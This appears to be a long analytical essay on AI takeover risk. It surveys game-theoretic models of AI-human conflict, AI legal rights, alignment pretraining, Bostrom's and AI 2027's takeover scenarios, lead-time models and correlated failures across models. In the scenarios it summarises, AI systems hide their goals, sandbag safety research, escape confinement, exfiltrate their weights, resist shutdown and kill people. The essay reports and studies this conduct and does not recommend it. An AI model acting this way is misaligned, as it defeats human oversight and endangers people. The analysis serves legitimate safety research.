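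If Δ is positive, confrontation pays. Waiting doesn't help, because the AI gets no stronger and the cost never falls.

For a patient AI with γ = 0.99 and r = 1 that faces a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, confronting is worth 99 minus its cost, and cooperating is worth 50.25. Confronting is therefore the better choice if its cost is below 48.75. The difference in value, Δ, is 47.75 at a cost of 1 and −1.25 at a cost of 50. Saklakov proves that for any finite cost and any chance of shutdown above zero, a sufficiently patient AI will confront. A short-sighted AI with γ = 0.5 would cooperate even if confrontation had no cost and it faced a 50% chance of shutdown at every step.

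The same formula shows how operators' suspicion could give an AI the incentive to confront them that they feared. If the patient AI loses 60 by confronting its operators, Δ is −11.25 and it cooperates. If nervous operators raise the chance of shutdown from 1% to 10%, cooperating is worth only 9.17, Δ rises to about 29.8, and the AI confronts them. If they never shut it down, it has no reason to confront them, even if it loses nothing by doing so. Saklakov holds p fixed in the model but notes that an AI expecting an attack would have a stronger incentive to confront.

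The first of the two main theorems is that an AI won't confront people if its values weigh heavily enough against doing so. This is close to true by definition, since the model represents an aligned AI as one with a very large C. The second theorem adds the human authority, which can trust the AI or shut it down pre-emptively. Peace can be stable if Δ is negative, but not if Δ is zero or more, because people then expect betrayal and act first.

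The second theorem is slightly too strong when Δ is exactly zero, since an indifferent AI has no reason to abandon a peaceful arrangement. A negative Δ doesn't guarantee peace. Saklakov describes the interaction as a kind of stag hunt, in which mutual attack can also be stable, so people have to know that the AI has nothing to gain by fighting. The theorem assumes they know this, which leaves out much of the suspicion that makes the dilemma dangerous. Calculating Δ for a complex system may take far more computing power than anyone has.

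The assumption that a takeover always succeeds matters even more. Suppose that in the first example an attempt fails half the time, and the AI gets nothing if it fails. Confronting people is then worth 49.5 minus any losses from the attempt itself. Cooperating is worth 50.25, so the AI should cooperate even if those losses are zero. The model therefore supports a narrower claim than its conclusion that a powerful, misaligned AI with long-term goals will confront people by default.

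Saklakov also conjectures that a single system with a Δ of zero or more could destabilise a whole group of AI systems, even if none of the others would gain from confrontation. Its attack, or the fear of one, could set off an arms race or force the others to fight. The paper doesn't specify the payoffs for a group or prove anything about one, and the outcome would depend on whether the other systems joined the attacker, stayed out or helped people stop it.

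### War as failed bargaining

Scholars used to explain wars by what an aggressor wanted. They later came to see war as a failure of bargaining, according to a researcher in an interview published by IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict. Disagreement alone doesn't explain why two sides fight when fighting is so destructive.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this theory to AI. Suppose people and an AI are competing for a pot of resources, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and war would destroy 20% of the pot. Each side can expect 40% of the original pot on average from fighting, so both would be better off with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that they might still fail to agree on a split, or to trust each other to keep to it.

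An AI and people might fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a war. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 80% and people put theirs at 70%, the AI expects to get 64% of the original resources from war and people expect 56%, so no split can satisfy both. Such disagreements are likely because nobody knows how to estimate the chance of victory from an AI's test scores, and there are no earlier wars between AI and people to learn from. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff. People who assume that AI will always be a docile tool might not even see that there is anything to negotiate.

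It is hard for people and AI to trust each other while AI is getting stronger. Suppose there are two pots of resources, one available now and one later, and whoever wins a war now gets 80% of both. People have an 80% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance later. Fighting now is worth 1.28 pots to them. If they wait, the AI can offer them as little as 16% of the second pot, because they could expect no more from a war by then. Even if it gave them the whole first pot, they would end up with only 1.16 pots. The AI could promise to be generous later, but nobody could make it keep that promise. The AI can also see that people have a reason to attack now, which gives it a reason to strike first.

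Similarly, an off switch is hard to bargain over because accepting one would leave the AI with less power to make people keep their side of the deal.

Goldstein adds that such a war would be hard to limit. Enemies sometimes settle on obvious stopping points, such as a coastline or a ban on gas, which the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. But an AI may have no civilians or cities, which would rule out a deal to spare each other's, and its data centres may be in human cities. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. If only one side escalates, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

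A reader of the LessWrong post introducing *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that an AI disaster might be more like a hurricane than a war, and that negotiation is a small part of how ants survive people. Goldstein largely avoids this objection by considering only AI with roughly human-level power. But if AI improves as quickly as the argument about trust assumes, it may not stay at that level for long.

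The comparison with states also has limits. Goldstein cites the ancient historian Thucydides, who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of the growing power of Athens. Sparta couldn't decide how fast Athens grew, but people can still decide whether to train a stronger AI. Goldstein therefore proposes limiting how fast capabilities grow and finding better ways to measure them. A more unusual proposal is to give AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a conflict would have a border. All of this assumes that "the AI" can make and keep a deal, which would be difficult for thousands of instances with different aims.

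### Whether legal rights could make peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, June 2026), Salib and Goldstein proposed giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They start from a world in which an AI is its owner's property and has no rights. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma between people and the AI, in which an attack by people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

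| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Peace would give each side a payoff of 3,000, but each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter the AI, because it already expects people to delete it.

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving the AI a right not to be shut down would be a fragile solution. The right benefits the AI at people's expense, so the AI would doubt that people would keep respecting it. The solution also fails under slightly different assumptions. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of that to make obeying better than fighting. They would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone.

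Trade makes both sides better off. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce a contract of that size, though they couldn't enforce a promise not to take over the world, because no court would survive a successful takeover. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Property rights would stop an AI's owner from confiscating its earnings, and the right to sue would discourage people from destroying the AI. Salib and Goldstein would not grant rights to self-improvement, reproduction or extensive privacy, which they think would make people less safe.

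These rights don't remove the security dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001, a side should choose it over an immediate attack only if it is about 99.9% sure that the other will also choose trade. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17% sure. The prospect of long and profitable trade can therefore make peace the better choice even for a side that thinks the other will probably attack.

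But both sides have to care about that future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed, but for an impatient trader no number of trades is enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trade, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth only 300 in total, far less than 5,000. Trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount factor is above 0.9994, which is plausible if trades happen many times a day but less so if each takes a month. Cooperation also depends on neither side knowing when the trading will end. If the AI knows when it will stop needing people, it has a reason to attack at that point, and people have a reason to attack earlier.

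Whether AI would ever stop needing people is disputed. Salib and Goldstein expect trade between AI and people to stay worthwhile long after AI surpasses people at every task. An AI would still gain by leaving less valuable work to people and spending its own time on more valuable work, an example of comparative advantage. But they accept that trade could stop being worthwhile if, for example, the AI was short of energy that people needed to survive. Trade would also stop being worthwhile if people had no useful work left to offer.

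Another objection is that rights would let an AI build up wealth and then buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would ban AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and impose heavy penalties for breaking the rules. They also argue that, at worst, rights would usually delay a conflict that would have happened anyway. This argument depends on their assumption that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack. If it would have cooperated without rights, giving it money and property makes it more dangerous without preventing a war.

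The best support for the proposal comes from human societies. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. All these traders were people with similar needs who could not copy themselves.

### Whether presuming hostility can produce it

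In these models, people who expect an attack can provoke one by preparing for it. Expectations might also affect an AI earlier, during training. Language models learn from text that includes stories about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI, and they may pick up from it how an AI is supposed to behave.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

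The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as making a successor loyal to the model's own goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second, which tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, new situations |
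|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that hostile stories make models worse is mixed. Adding them raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions and had no effect on the second. Random guessing would give 50%, so the increase is hard to interpret as a model turning hostile. Filtering had a larger effect, but it removed most discussion of AI, whether hostile or not, so the result can't be attributed to hostile portrayals alone.

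The stories of aligned AI had a much clearer effect, and it largely survived post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. When Tice and colleagues told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on added stories of aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The model trained on added stories of misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour made it easier to train away. But the harm persisted in some versions given these stories only late in training.

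The models only had to pick an answer, and they were too weak to be tested on long tasks. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results varied by chance, and they didn't use some of the post-training methods that leading companies rely on. It is unknown whether a much larger model would respond the same way.

Even if it would, the results don't support keeping quiet about the dangers of AI. Many of the documents that helped most described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it. Adding these documents worked better than removing all discussion of AI.

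## How one system could pull ahead of all the others

An AI that turned against people would also have to deal with other AI systems, many of them working for people. In the best-known takeover scenario, one system improves so fast that nothing else can stop it. It speeds up its own development, hides its progress, gains a decisive strategic advantage and removes anyone who could still challenge it.

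### Bostrom's version

Bostrom's scenario in *Superintelligence* begins when researchers build a "seed AI" that can help improve itself. According to *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to the book, the seed AI becomes increasingly useful in this work until it is responsible for most of its own progress. Bostrom calls this the crossover point. An "intelligence explosion" follows, as each improvement helps the system make the next.

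The system then prepares in secret. It works out a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if people have confined it, escapes. It acts openly only when it is strong enough, perhaps starting with a strike against humanity and any automated systems that could intelligently resist it.

By then the system may have what Bostrom calls superpowers in areas such as hacking, persuasion, technology research and making money. Under his definition, a system has a hacking superpower only if it is substantially better at hacking than the rest of civilisation combined.

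A modest head start could be enough for one system to pull ahead of all the others. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system needs nine months to go from human level to the crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If a project has a six-month lead, it reaches strong superintelligence while its closest rival is still three months short of the crossover point and depends mostly on people for its improvement.

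People have to supply the laboratory, the computers and the early research. The system then needs a way to escape, such as a network connection, a deceived employee or a flaw in the containment. To act openly, it also needs physical equipment, or people who will build that equipment without knowing its purpose. Bostrom's system can escape and get the equipment because it has superpowers, so his scenario depends almost entirely on the intelligence explosion. If progress stalls slightly above human level, the system will still be confined and won't have those superpowers to help it get out.

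### A version in which people provide the access

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. Together they make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week, limited only by the computing power available for experiments.

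Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty only within a narrow range of checkable claims. The resulting system wants to continue AI research and gain influence, and it cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. Individual copies don't mind shutdown, which is routine in their work, but as a group they try to survive and expand, so they count as one actor by the test in the first section.

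Agent-4, which OpenBrain keeps secret from the public, conceals its goals from the company. It stays rather than trying to escape, because as long as the company trusts it, it will get to design its successor, Agent-5, and can make that system loyal to itself. Meanwhile it deliberately does poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it.

The safety team becomes suspicious anyway. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that read its internal activity keep picking up thoughts of deception and takeover. None of this is proof, and OpenBrain's Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

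In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 arrives in November 2027 as 400,000 copies with a shared memory. It advises politicians and military leaders, who soon can't imagine working without it. It could attempt a coup in December, but it waits because people could probably still shut it down. By mid-2028 it controls nearly all of OpenBrain's computing power, and officials almost always accept its recommendations. In the ending described in the scenario's summary, the United States uses the AI to industrialise rapidly and build robots. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon.

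People help the AI at every stage: they put Agent-4 in charge of the company's computer security, vote to keep it running, bring its successor, Agent-5, into government and build the robots. AI 2027 says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. The story therefore requires less extraordinary ability than Bostrom's, but it depends on a series of human decisions that favor the AI. If two members of the committee had voted differently, OpenBrain would have stopped using Agent-4.

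The story also depends on a rival, DeepCent, that is close enough to frighten the Americans into carrying on but too far behind to stop Agent-5. In an alternative ending, OpenBrain slows down and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee, so there is no AI takeover. China's AI is also superintelligent by then, and misaligned, but it is weaker and agrees to cooperate in return for resources in deep space.

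### Whether gradual progress could produce one winner

Both stories involve explosive progress over about a year. Christiano expects slower progress, "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", with many projects advancing together and learning from one another. People who expect such a "soft takeoff" often conclude that no single system could dominate, because rivals would always be close behind and could unite against it.

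Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's description in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but still put the chance that one project or AI would become able to take over the world at 30% or more. The argument starts from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years. Kokotajlo guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910, and concludes that a 30-year lead would have been enough for world conquest in the industrial age. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it becomes 100 times faster, about four months should be.

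Kokotajlo argues that one project could pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In a simple model, every project can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead of every other. Secrets can also last long enough to matter. The Soviet Union, for example, had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. Investors tolerate years of losses from AI companies, so a leading project might not have to sell its best ideas.

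Kokotajlo explained a mistake in this argument in 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage). The mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of their acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. Published research is like the wind because it speeds up everyone.

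Suppose the leader has 100 secret discoveries and its rivals gain 100 a year. Its rivals would need a year to catch up. If the rivals' pace rises tenfold and the leader still has 100 secrets, they would need only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secrets.

But on Kokotajlo's account, the lead needed for world conquest also gets shorter as progress speeds up. At the old pace, the necessary lead is 30 years, or 3,000 discoveries. At ten times that pace, it is three years, which is still 3,000 discoveries. A leader with 100 secret discoveries is as far from the target as before. If everything speeds up equally, a single winner is no more likely than at the old pace.

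Some things will probably speed up more than others. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call this "asymmetric acceleration" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, while people still think and hold meetings at their usual speed. Then whoever was ahead could build up secrets before spies found them or other countries agreed on a response. Kokotajlo thinks this probably makes a single winner more likely than in the past, but isn't sure that it outweighs the effect of shared research.

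Whether one system could pull ahead also depends on how concentrated the research is. Kokotajlo estimates that one company could probably get far enough ahead if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agrees that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could use lobbying and activism to take over the government from within. Agent-5 does much the same in AI 2027.

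The correction makes it harder for gradual progress to produce a single winner, but doesn't rule one out. The argument now depends less on the speed of AI progress and more on who does the research and how well they can keep it secret.

### How far apart the leading developers are

*AI 2027* gives OpenBrain no serious American competitor. By early 2026 this looked less realistic, since several companies were competing for the lead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore starts with two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain and DeepCent more than six months behind. These gaps are assumptions, but several companies are still competing for the lead in late 2026, with the strongest publicly available models coming from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

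A close race between companies is some evidence against a single winner, because it suggests that they quickly reproduce one another's advances. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the public sees only the models that companies choose to release, which in AI 2027 are months behind their internal ones. Two companies could release equally good products while one has a much stronger system in its laboratory.

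A lead of the same length can also matter more as research speeds up. At one point in AI 2027, OpenBrain's research is going 25 times as fast as it would without AI, so a month's lead represents about two years of progress at the old pace. A rival that is speeding up too may still need only a month to catch up, so the lead is decisive only if the leading system can use that month to prevent the rival from catching up or to make catching up irrelevant.

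A company's lead is also different from its AI's lead. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. DeepCent's AI then allies with the stolen copy. The American government shuts Agent-4 down at OpenBrain and sells most of the company's computing power to a competitor. OpenBrain has lost its lead, but Agent-4 is still running elsewhere, which a ranking of companies would not show.

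### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Whether a month is long enough to do something decisive is the subject of a model that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set out in a 2023 draft paper. They consider two power-seeking AI systems, one of which starts earlier, and four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (T) runs from when a system comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
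- Lag time (L) is how long after the first system's takeoff begins the second system's takeoff begins.
- Attack time (A) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (D) is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and put in place a defence.

An attack here is any action that permanently disempowers an undefended rival. The first system attacks as soon as it can, and the second defends itself as soon as it can.

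If the clock starts when the first system begins its takeoff, that system can complete an attack at time T + A. The second system starts L later, so its defence is ready at L + T + D. The first system wins, and the outcome is unipolar, if

T + A < L + T + D

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels out:

A < L + D

In this model, the length of the takeoff therefore does not matter, provided that it is the same for both systems. A lead of a month is decisive if an attack takes a week, but may matter little if an attack takes a year. To survive, the second system must prepare its defence in less time than the first takes to prepare its attack, and the difference must be greater than the lag.

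Nobody knows the real values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each one as normally distributed. They work through two cases without specifying a unit, but it may help to think of days.

| Case | Mean lag | Mean attack time | Mean defence time | Comparison of the means | Probability of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead, quick attack | 60 | 6 | 3 | 6 is less than 63 | Close to 1 |
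| Short lead, slow attack | 15 | 30 | 3 | 30 is more than 18 | About 0.003 |

The second probability is easy to check. The first system wins if the lag plus the defence time minus the attack time is above zero. On average, this result is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. The standard deviations are 3 for the lag, 3 for the attack and 1 for the defence, which combine to √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. To win, the first system needs a result at least 2.75 or so standard deviations above the average, which happens roughly three times in a thousand.

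Such a small probability depends on knowing the times very precisely. Tripling all three standard deviations raises it from 0.003 to about 0.18. The first case hardly changes, because 63 is much larger than 6. An extreme probability is believable only when the gap between the two sides of the inequality is large compared with the uncertainty.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect the timing to favour a single winner. They rely on research suggesting that in computer security, attack is easier than defence when neither side has invested much. If each side has time to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. But with enough time and money, the defender can find and fix most of the flaws and may gain the advantage. Their argument for a long lag is weaker. They say that sudden jumps in ability could produce one,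 but that more projects would narrow the gaps between competitors, and several projects already exist.

### What isolation changes

In this model, cutting AI systems off from the internet makes attack and defence take longer. If it adds the same delay d to both, the condition becomes

A + d < L + D + d

and the delay cancels out, just as takeoff time did. Isolating both systems for an extra month gives people another month to act, but it doesn't affect which system wins.

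In the case with a long lead, the first system is ready to attack 57 days before the second has its defence in place. Keeping the first system away from its rival for 58 extra days would delay only the attack, and would therefore lead to a multipolar outcome. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this kind of outcome is safer, partly because a large group of AI systems would include some aligned ones even if only one in ten were aligned.

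Speeding up the defence doesn't always help. With a lag of 60 and an attack time of 6, the first system would win even if defence took no time, because it would strike before the second had finished its takeoff. Engineers would then have to build the defences before the second system could act for itself.

Some restrictions slow work down by a percentage instead of adding a fixed delay. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the lag is 51, attack takes 100 and defence takes 50. The first system narrowly wins, because lag plus defence comes to 101. If both systems have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 while lag plus defence comes to 126, and the second system survives. The slowdown helps the second system because it adds more time to attack than to defence. If defence takes longer than attack, slowing both by the same percentage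 never saves the second system.

Fully isolating a system probably delays its attacks more than its defence, because it can look for flaws in its own software without a network but can't reach a rival without some connection. The isolation also has to last. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 in a secure data centre but later releases its successor as a product, with everyone's approval.

### How well the assumptions hold up

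The easiest assumption to relax is that the first system attacks as soon as possible. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider systems that weigh what they could gain and lose by attacking, using much the same inequality as in the section on power-seeking. They conclude that the first system will almost always attack unless a failed attack would have severe consequences, such as retaliation or the loss of trade with its rival.

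The leading system also has to know that it is ahead. If a rival might be further ahead, an attack is less likely to work and defence is more valuable, because the rival may already be preparing to strike. Secrecy between companies can therefore work against a takeover, since it may keep a leading system from finding out that it is in the lead, even as it hides that system from the public.

Adding more rivals makes an attack even less attractive, since the first system has to beat every one of them to end up alone. If it has a 90% chance against each of five rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating them all is 59%. But the outcomes may well not be independent. If all five rivals run on similar software, the first system could use a single flaw to defeat them all.

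The model also rules out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this by arguing that a stronger system could take whatever its rival conceded and attack anyway. But both AI Futures Project stories include a bargain between AI systems. In the one with several competitors, Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI merge into a single organisation made up of copies of both, so that neither can betray the other. The model cannot represent two systems becoming one without an attack.

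One attack would probably not be decisive either. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say they had computer security in mind, where a single intrusion might destroy a system and a good enough defence might keep everyone out for ever. But an AI with copies in several countries is hard to destroy in one operation. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 loses its place at OpenBrain, and DeepCent later freezes its copies too. By that time Agent-4 has smuggled other copies to data centres around the world, and it then publishes its weights for anyone to run.

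The course of the takeoff matters if attacks can fail and more capable attackers are more likely to succeed. In Bostrom's example, a six-month lead gives the greatest advantage when the leader is superintelligent and its rival hasn't reached the crossover point. In the basic model, this lead is no different from any other six-month lead, because attacks always succeed against undefended systems and never against defended ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open which approach is more realistic.

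Takeoff time cancels out only if it is the same for both systems. If the first takes T₁ and the second takes T₂, the condition becomes

A < L + (T₂ − T₁) + D

In the earlier case, with a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the second system survives if its takeoff is 58 days shorter than the first's. Its effective lag is then two days, so lag plus defence takes five days, less than the attack time. It might catch up like this by copying published methods or stealing the leader's weights. A slower takeoff would put it further behind. In AI 2027, DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power and falls from two months behind to three. Safety work could also widen the gap. If aligned systems take longer to develop, an aligned system that starts second will have a lag longer than the time between the two starting dates.

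A system that defeats every other AI still has to deal with people, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think their model applies to that conflict. Humanity has no takeoff time, and overpowering it would probably be more like a conventional war than a computer intrusion. Agent-5, for example, is months ahead of its nearest competitor in December 2027, but it doesn't attempt a coup because people could still switch it off.

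## Whether more systems would make people safer

If one AI system defeats every rival, people's future depends on that system's goals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer if several systems survived. Suppose, as they do, that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. The single system in a unipolar outcome would then have a 10% chance of being aligned, whereas about a tenth of the systems in a large multipolar population would be on humanity's side.

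If a tenth of the systems are aligned, that may or may not be enough to protect people. The answer to the thought experiment depends heavily on how many aligned systems we assume are needed.

### How many allies people need

Suppose there are ten systems, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). If one aligned system is enough to protect everyone, ten systems are much safer than one. But if protecting people takes a majority of the ten, the chance falls to about 0.015%, and a single system, with its 10% chance of being aligned, would be much safer.

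Having allies is less useful if one bad system can ruin everyone. Suppose developers get very good at alignment, so that each system is 99% likely to be safe. With 100 such systems, there is still a 63% chance that at least one is unsafe. Each of the hundred would have to be 99.99% likely to be safe to bring that risk down to the 1% that a single system poses.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people may survive if a "critical mass" of the systems is aligned. This needn't be a majority, but they don't say how many systems it would take. If each of 100 systems has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there is a 98% chance that at least five are aligned and a 0.2% chance that at least twenty are. A larger population makes the aligned share more predictable, but that helps people only if the share is large enough.

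Beren (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that much depends on whether attack or defence is easier. If attack is much easier, a single misaligned system could do immense damage or even take over. If defence is at least as easy, the aligned systems can contain a rogue one, much as societies contain criminals. But most people in those societies are law-abiding, while nine in ten systems in the thought experiment are misaligned.

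The rule may also differ from one danger to another. A single misaligned system might be able to release an engineered virus, but to take over a government it might have to defeat every system that defends it. One aligned system could protect everyone by designing a vaccine, because people can copy the design.

### When the systems share a flaw

These calculations assume that each system's alignment is independent of the others', but real systems have a lot in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, notes that competing companies train on overlapping public text, derive models from common bases and use the same tests. A mistake in a shared method could make all their systems misaligned in the same way. In the extreme case, ten systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, with the same odds as for a single system.

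| What people need, if each system has a 10% chance of being aligned | Ten independent systems | Ten systems that amount to one draw |
|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned | 65% | 10% |
| A majority aligned | 0.015% | 10% |
| All ten aligned | One in ten billion | 10% |

If people need only one of ten systems as an ally, a flaw shared by all ten removes the advantage of having more than one. But people who need a majority are better off when the systems are all alike, because if one is an ally, all ten are.

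If 100 systems each have a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 63% if they fail independently and 1% if they are perfectly similar. In that 1% of cases, however, all 100 are unsafe, so no safe system is left to contain the others. The average number of unsafe systems is one either way. Independent failures are therefore better if the safe systems can contain the unsafe ones, but perfect similarity is better if a single failure would be fatal anyway.

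### How often models make the same mistakes

Current models are somewhere between these extremes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Models may therefore be growing more alike as they improve.

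In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For human forecasters the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If every pair of n forecasters has an error correlation of r, and all are equally accurate, then averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

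n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, and adding more models barely raises that number. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.6.

Correlations between pairs of systems can also hide the risk that every system fails at once. Imagine three systems that each fail on half of all days, with any two failing together on a quarter of days. All three might then fail together on a quarter of days, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs don't generally determine how often all the systems fail together, then measures joint failure in 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same problem wrong on 5.2% of a set of maths questions, compared with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. The estimate is rough because it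 rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure.

The benefit of having more systems also depends on how many of them need to be right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote chose the right answer on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. An aligned AI system might similarly be of limited use if people can't tell it from the others.

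Mixing different models helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers twelve models, voting achieved less than half the improvement it would have if failures had been independent.

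Adding copies of one model helps much less. According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), combining the numerical estimates of 30 agents typically reduced the error by only 1% or 2%. Unbiased, independent estimates would have reduced it by 57% to 85%.

All these figures depend on what counts as independent. Two students who both fail a very hard question, for example, haven't necessarily copied from each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically depending on the baseline, models and questions chosen.

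A wrong answer in an exam is also different from a bad goal. The shutdown tests described earlier found large differences between companies' models, which is some evidence that developers don't all produce the same faults. But they provide little evidence about flaws that stay hidden during testing, and those flaws are the most likely to reach every system.

### What people could gain from several systems

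Beren's main argument for several systems is that people would get more than one attempt at making powerful AI safe. If the first powerful AI turns out badly but can't dominate, developers can learn from it before they build the next. Beren doubts that alignment researchers in 2015 could have made GPT-4 safe on the first try, because they didn't know what such a system would look like. Trial and error with earlier models eventually produced techniques that worked reasonably well. This is a good argument as long as the early failures are visible and people survive them.

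Several systems could also check one another. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of experts' arguments about AI risk, reports that LeCun expects an AI trying to manipulate someone to have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart. But the assistant would have to spot the attacker's tricks, which is harder if the two systems share weaknesses. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders overrated the less accurate ones because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. Graders can make this mistake without deliberately covering for another system.

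It is also hard for people to notice when such checks fail. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a shared error looks like successful confirmation, since every system confidently reports the same result. It recommends treating unanimous agreement about a new or ambiguous situation as a possible warning sign, and including human reviewers or rule-based checks that don't depend on a language model.

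People might have more bargaining power in a world with several systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to a small state, which can gain influence by joining a coalition even if it could never win a war alone. If two AI systems were closely matched, even modest human help might decide which one won. A single dominant system would have no rival for people to side with. The comparison holds only while people have something to contribute, such as electricity, legal authority or physical labour.

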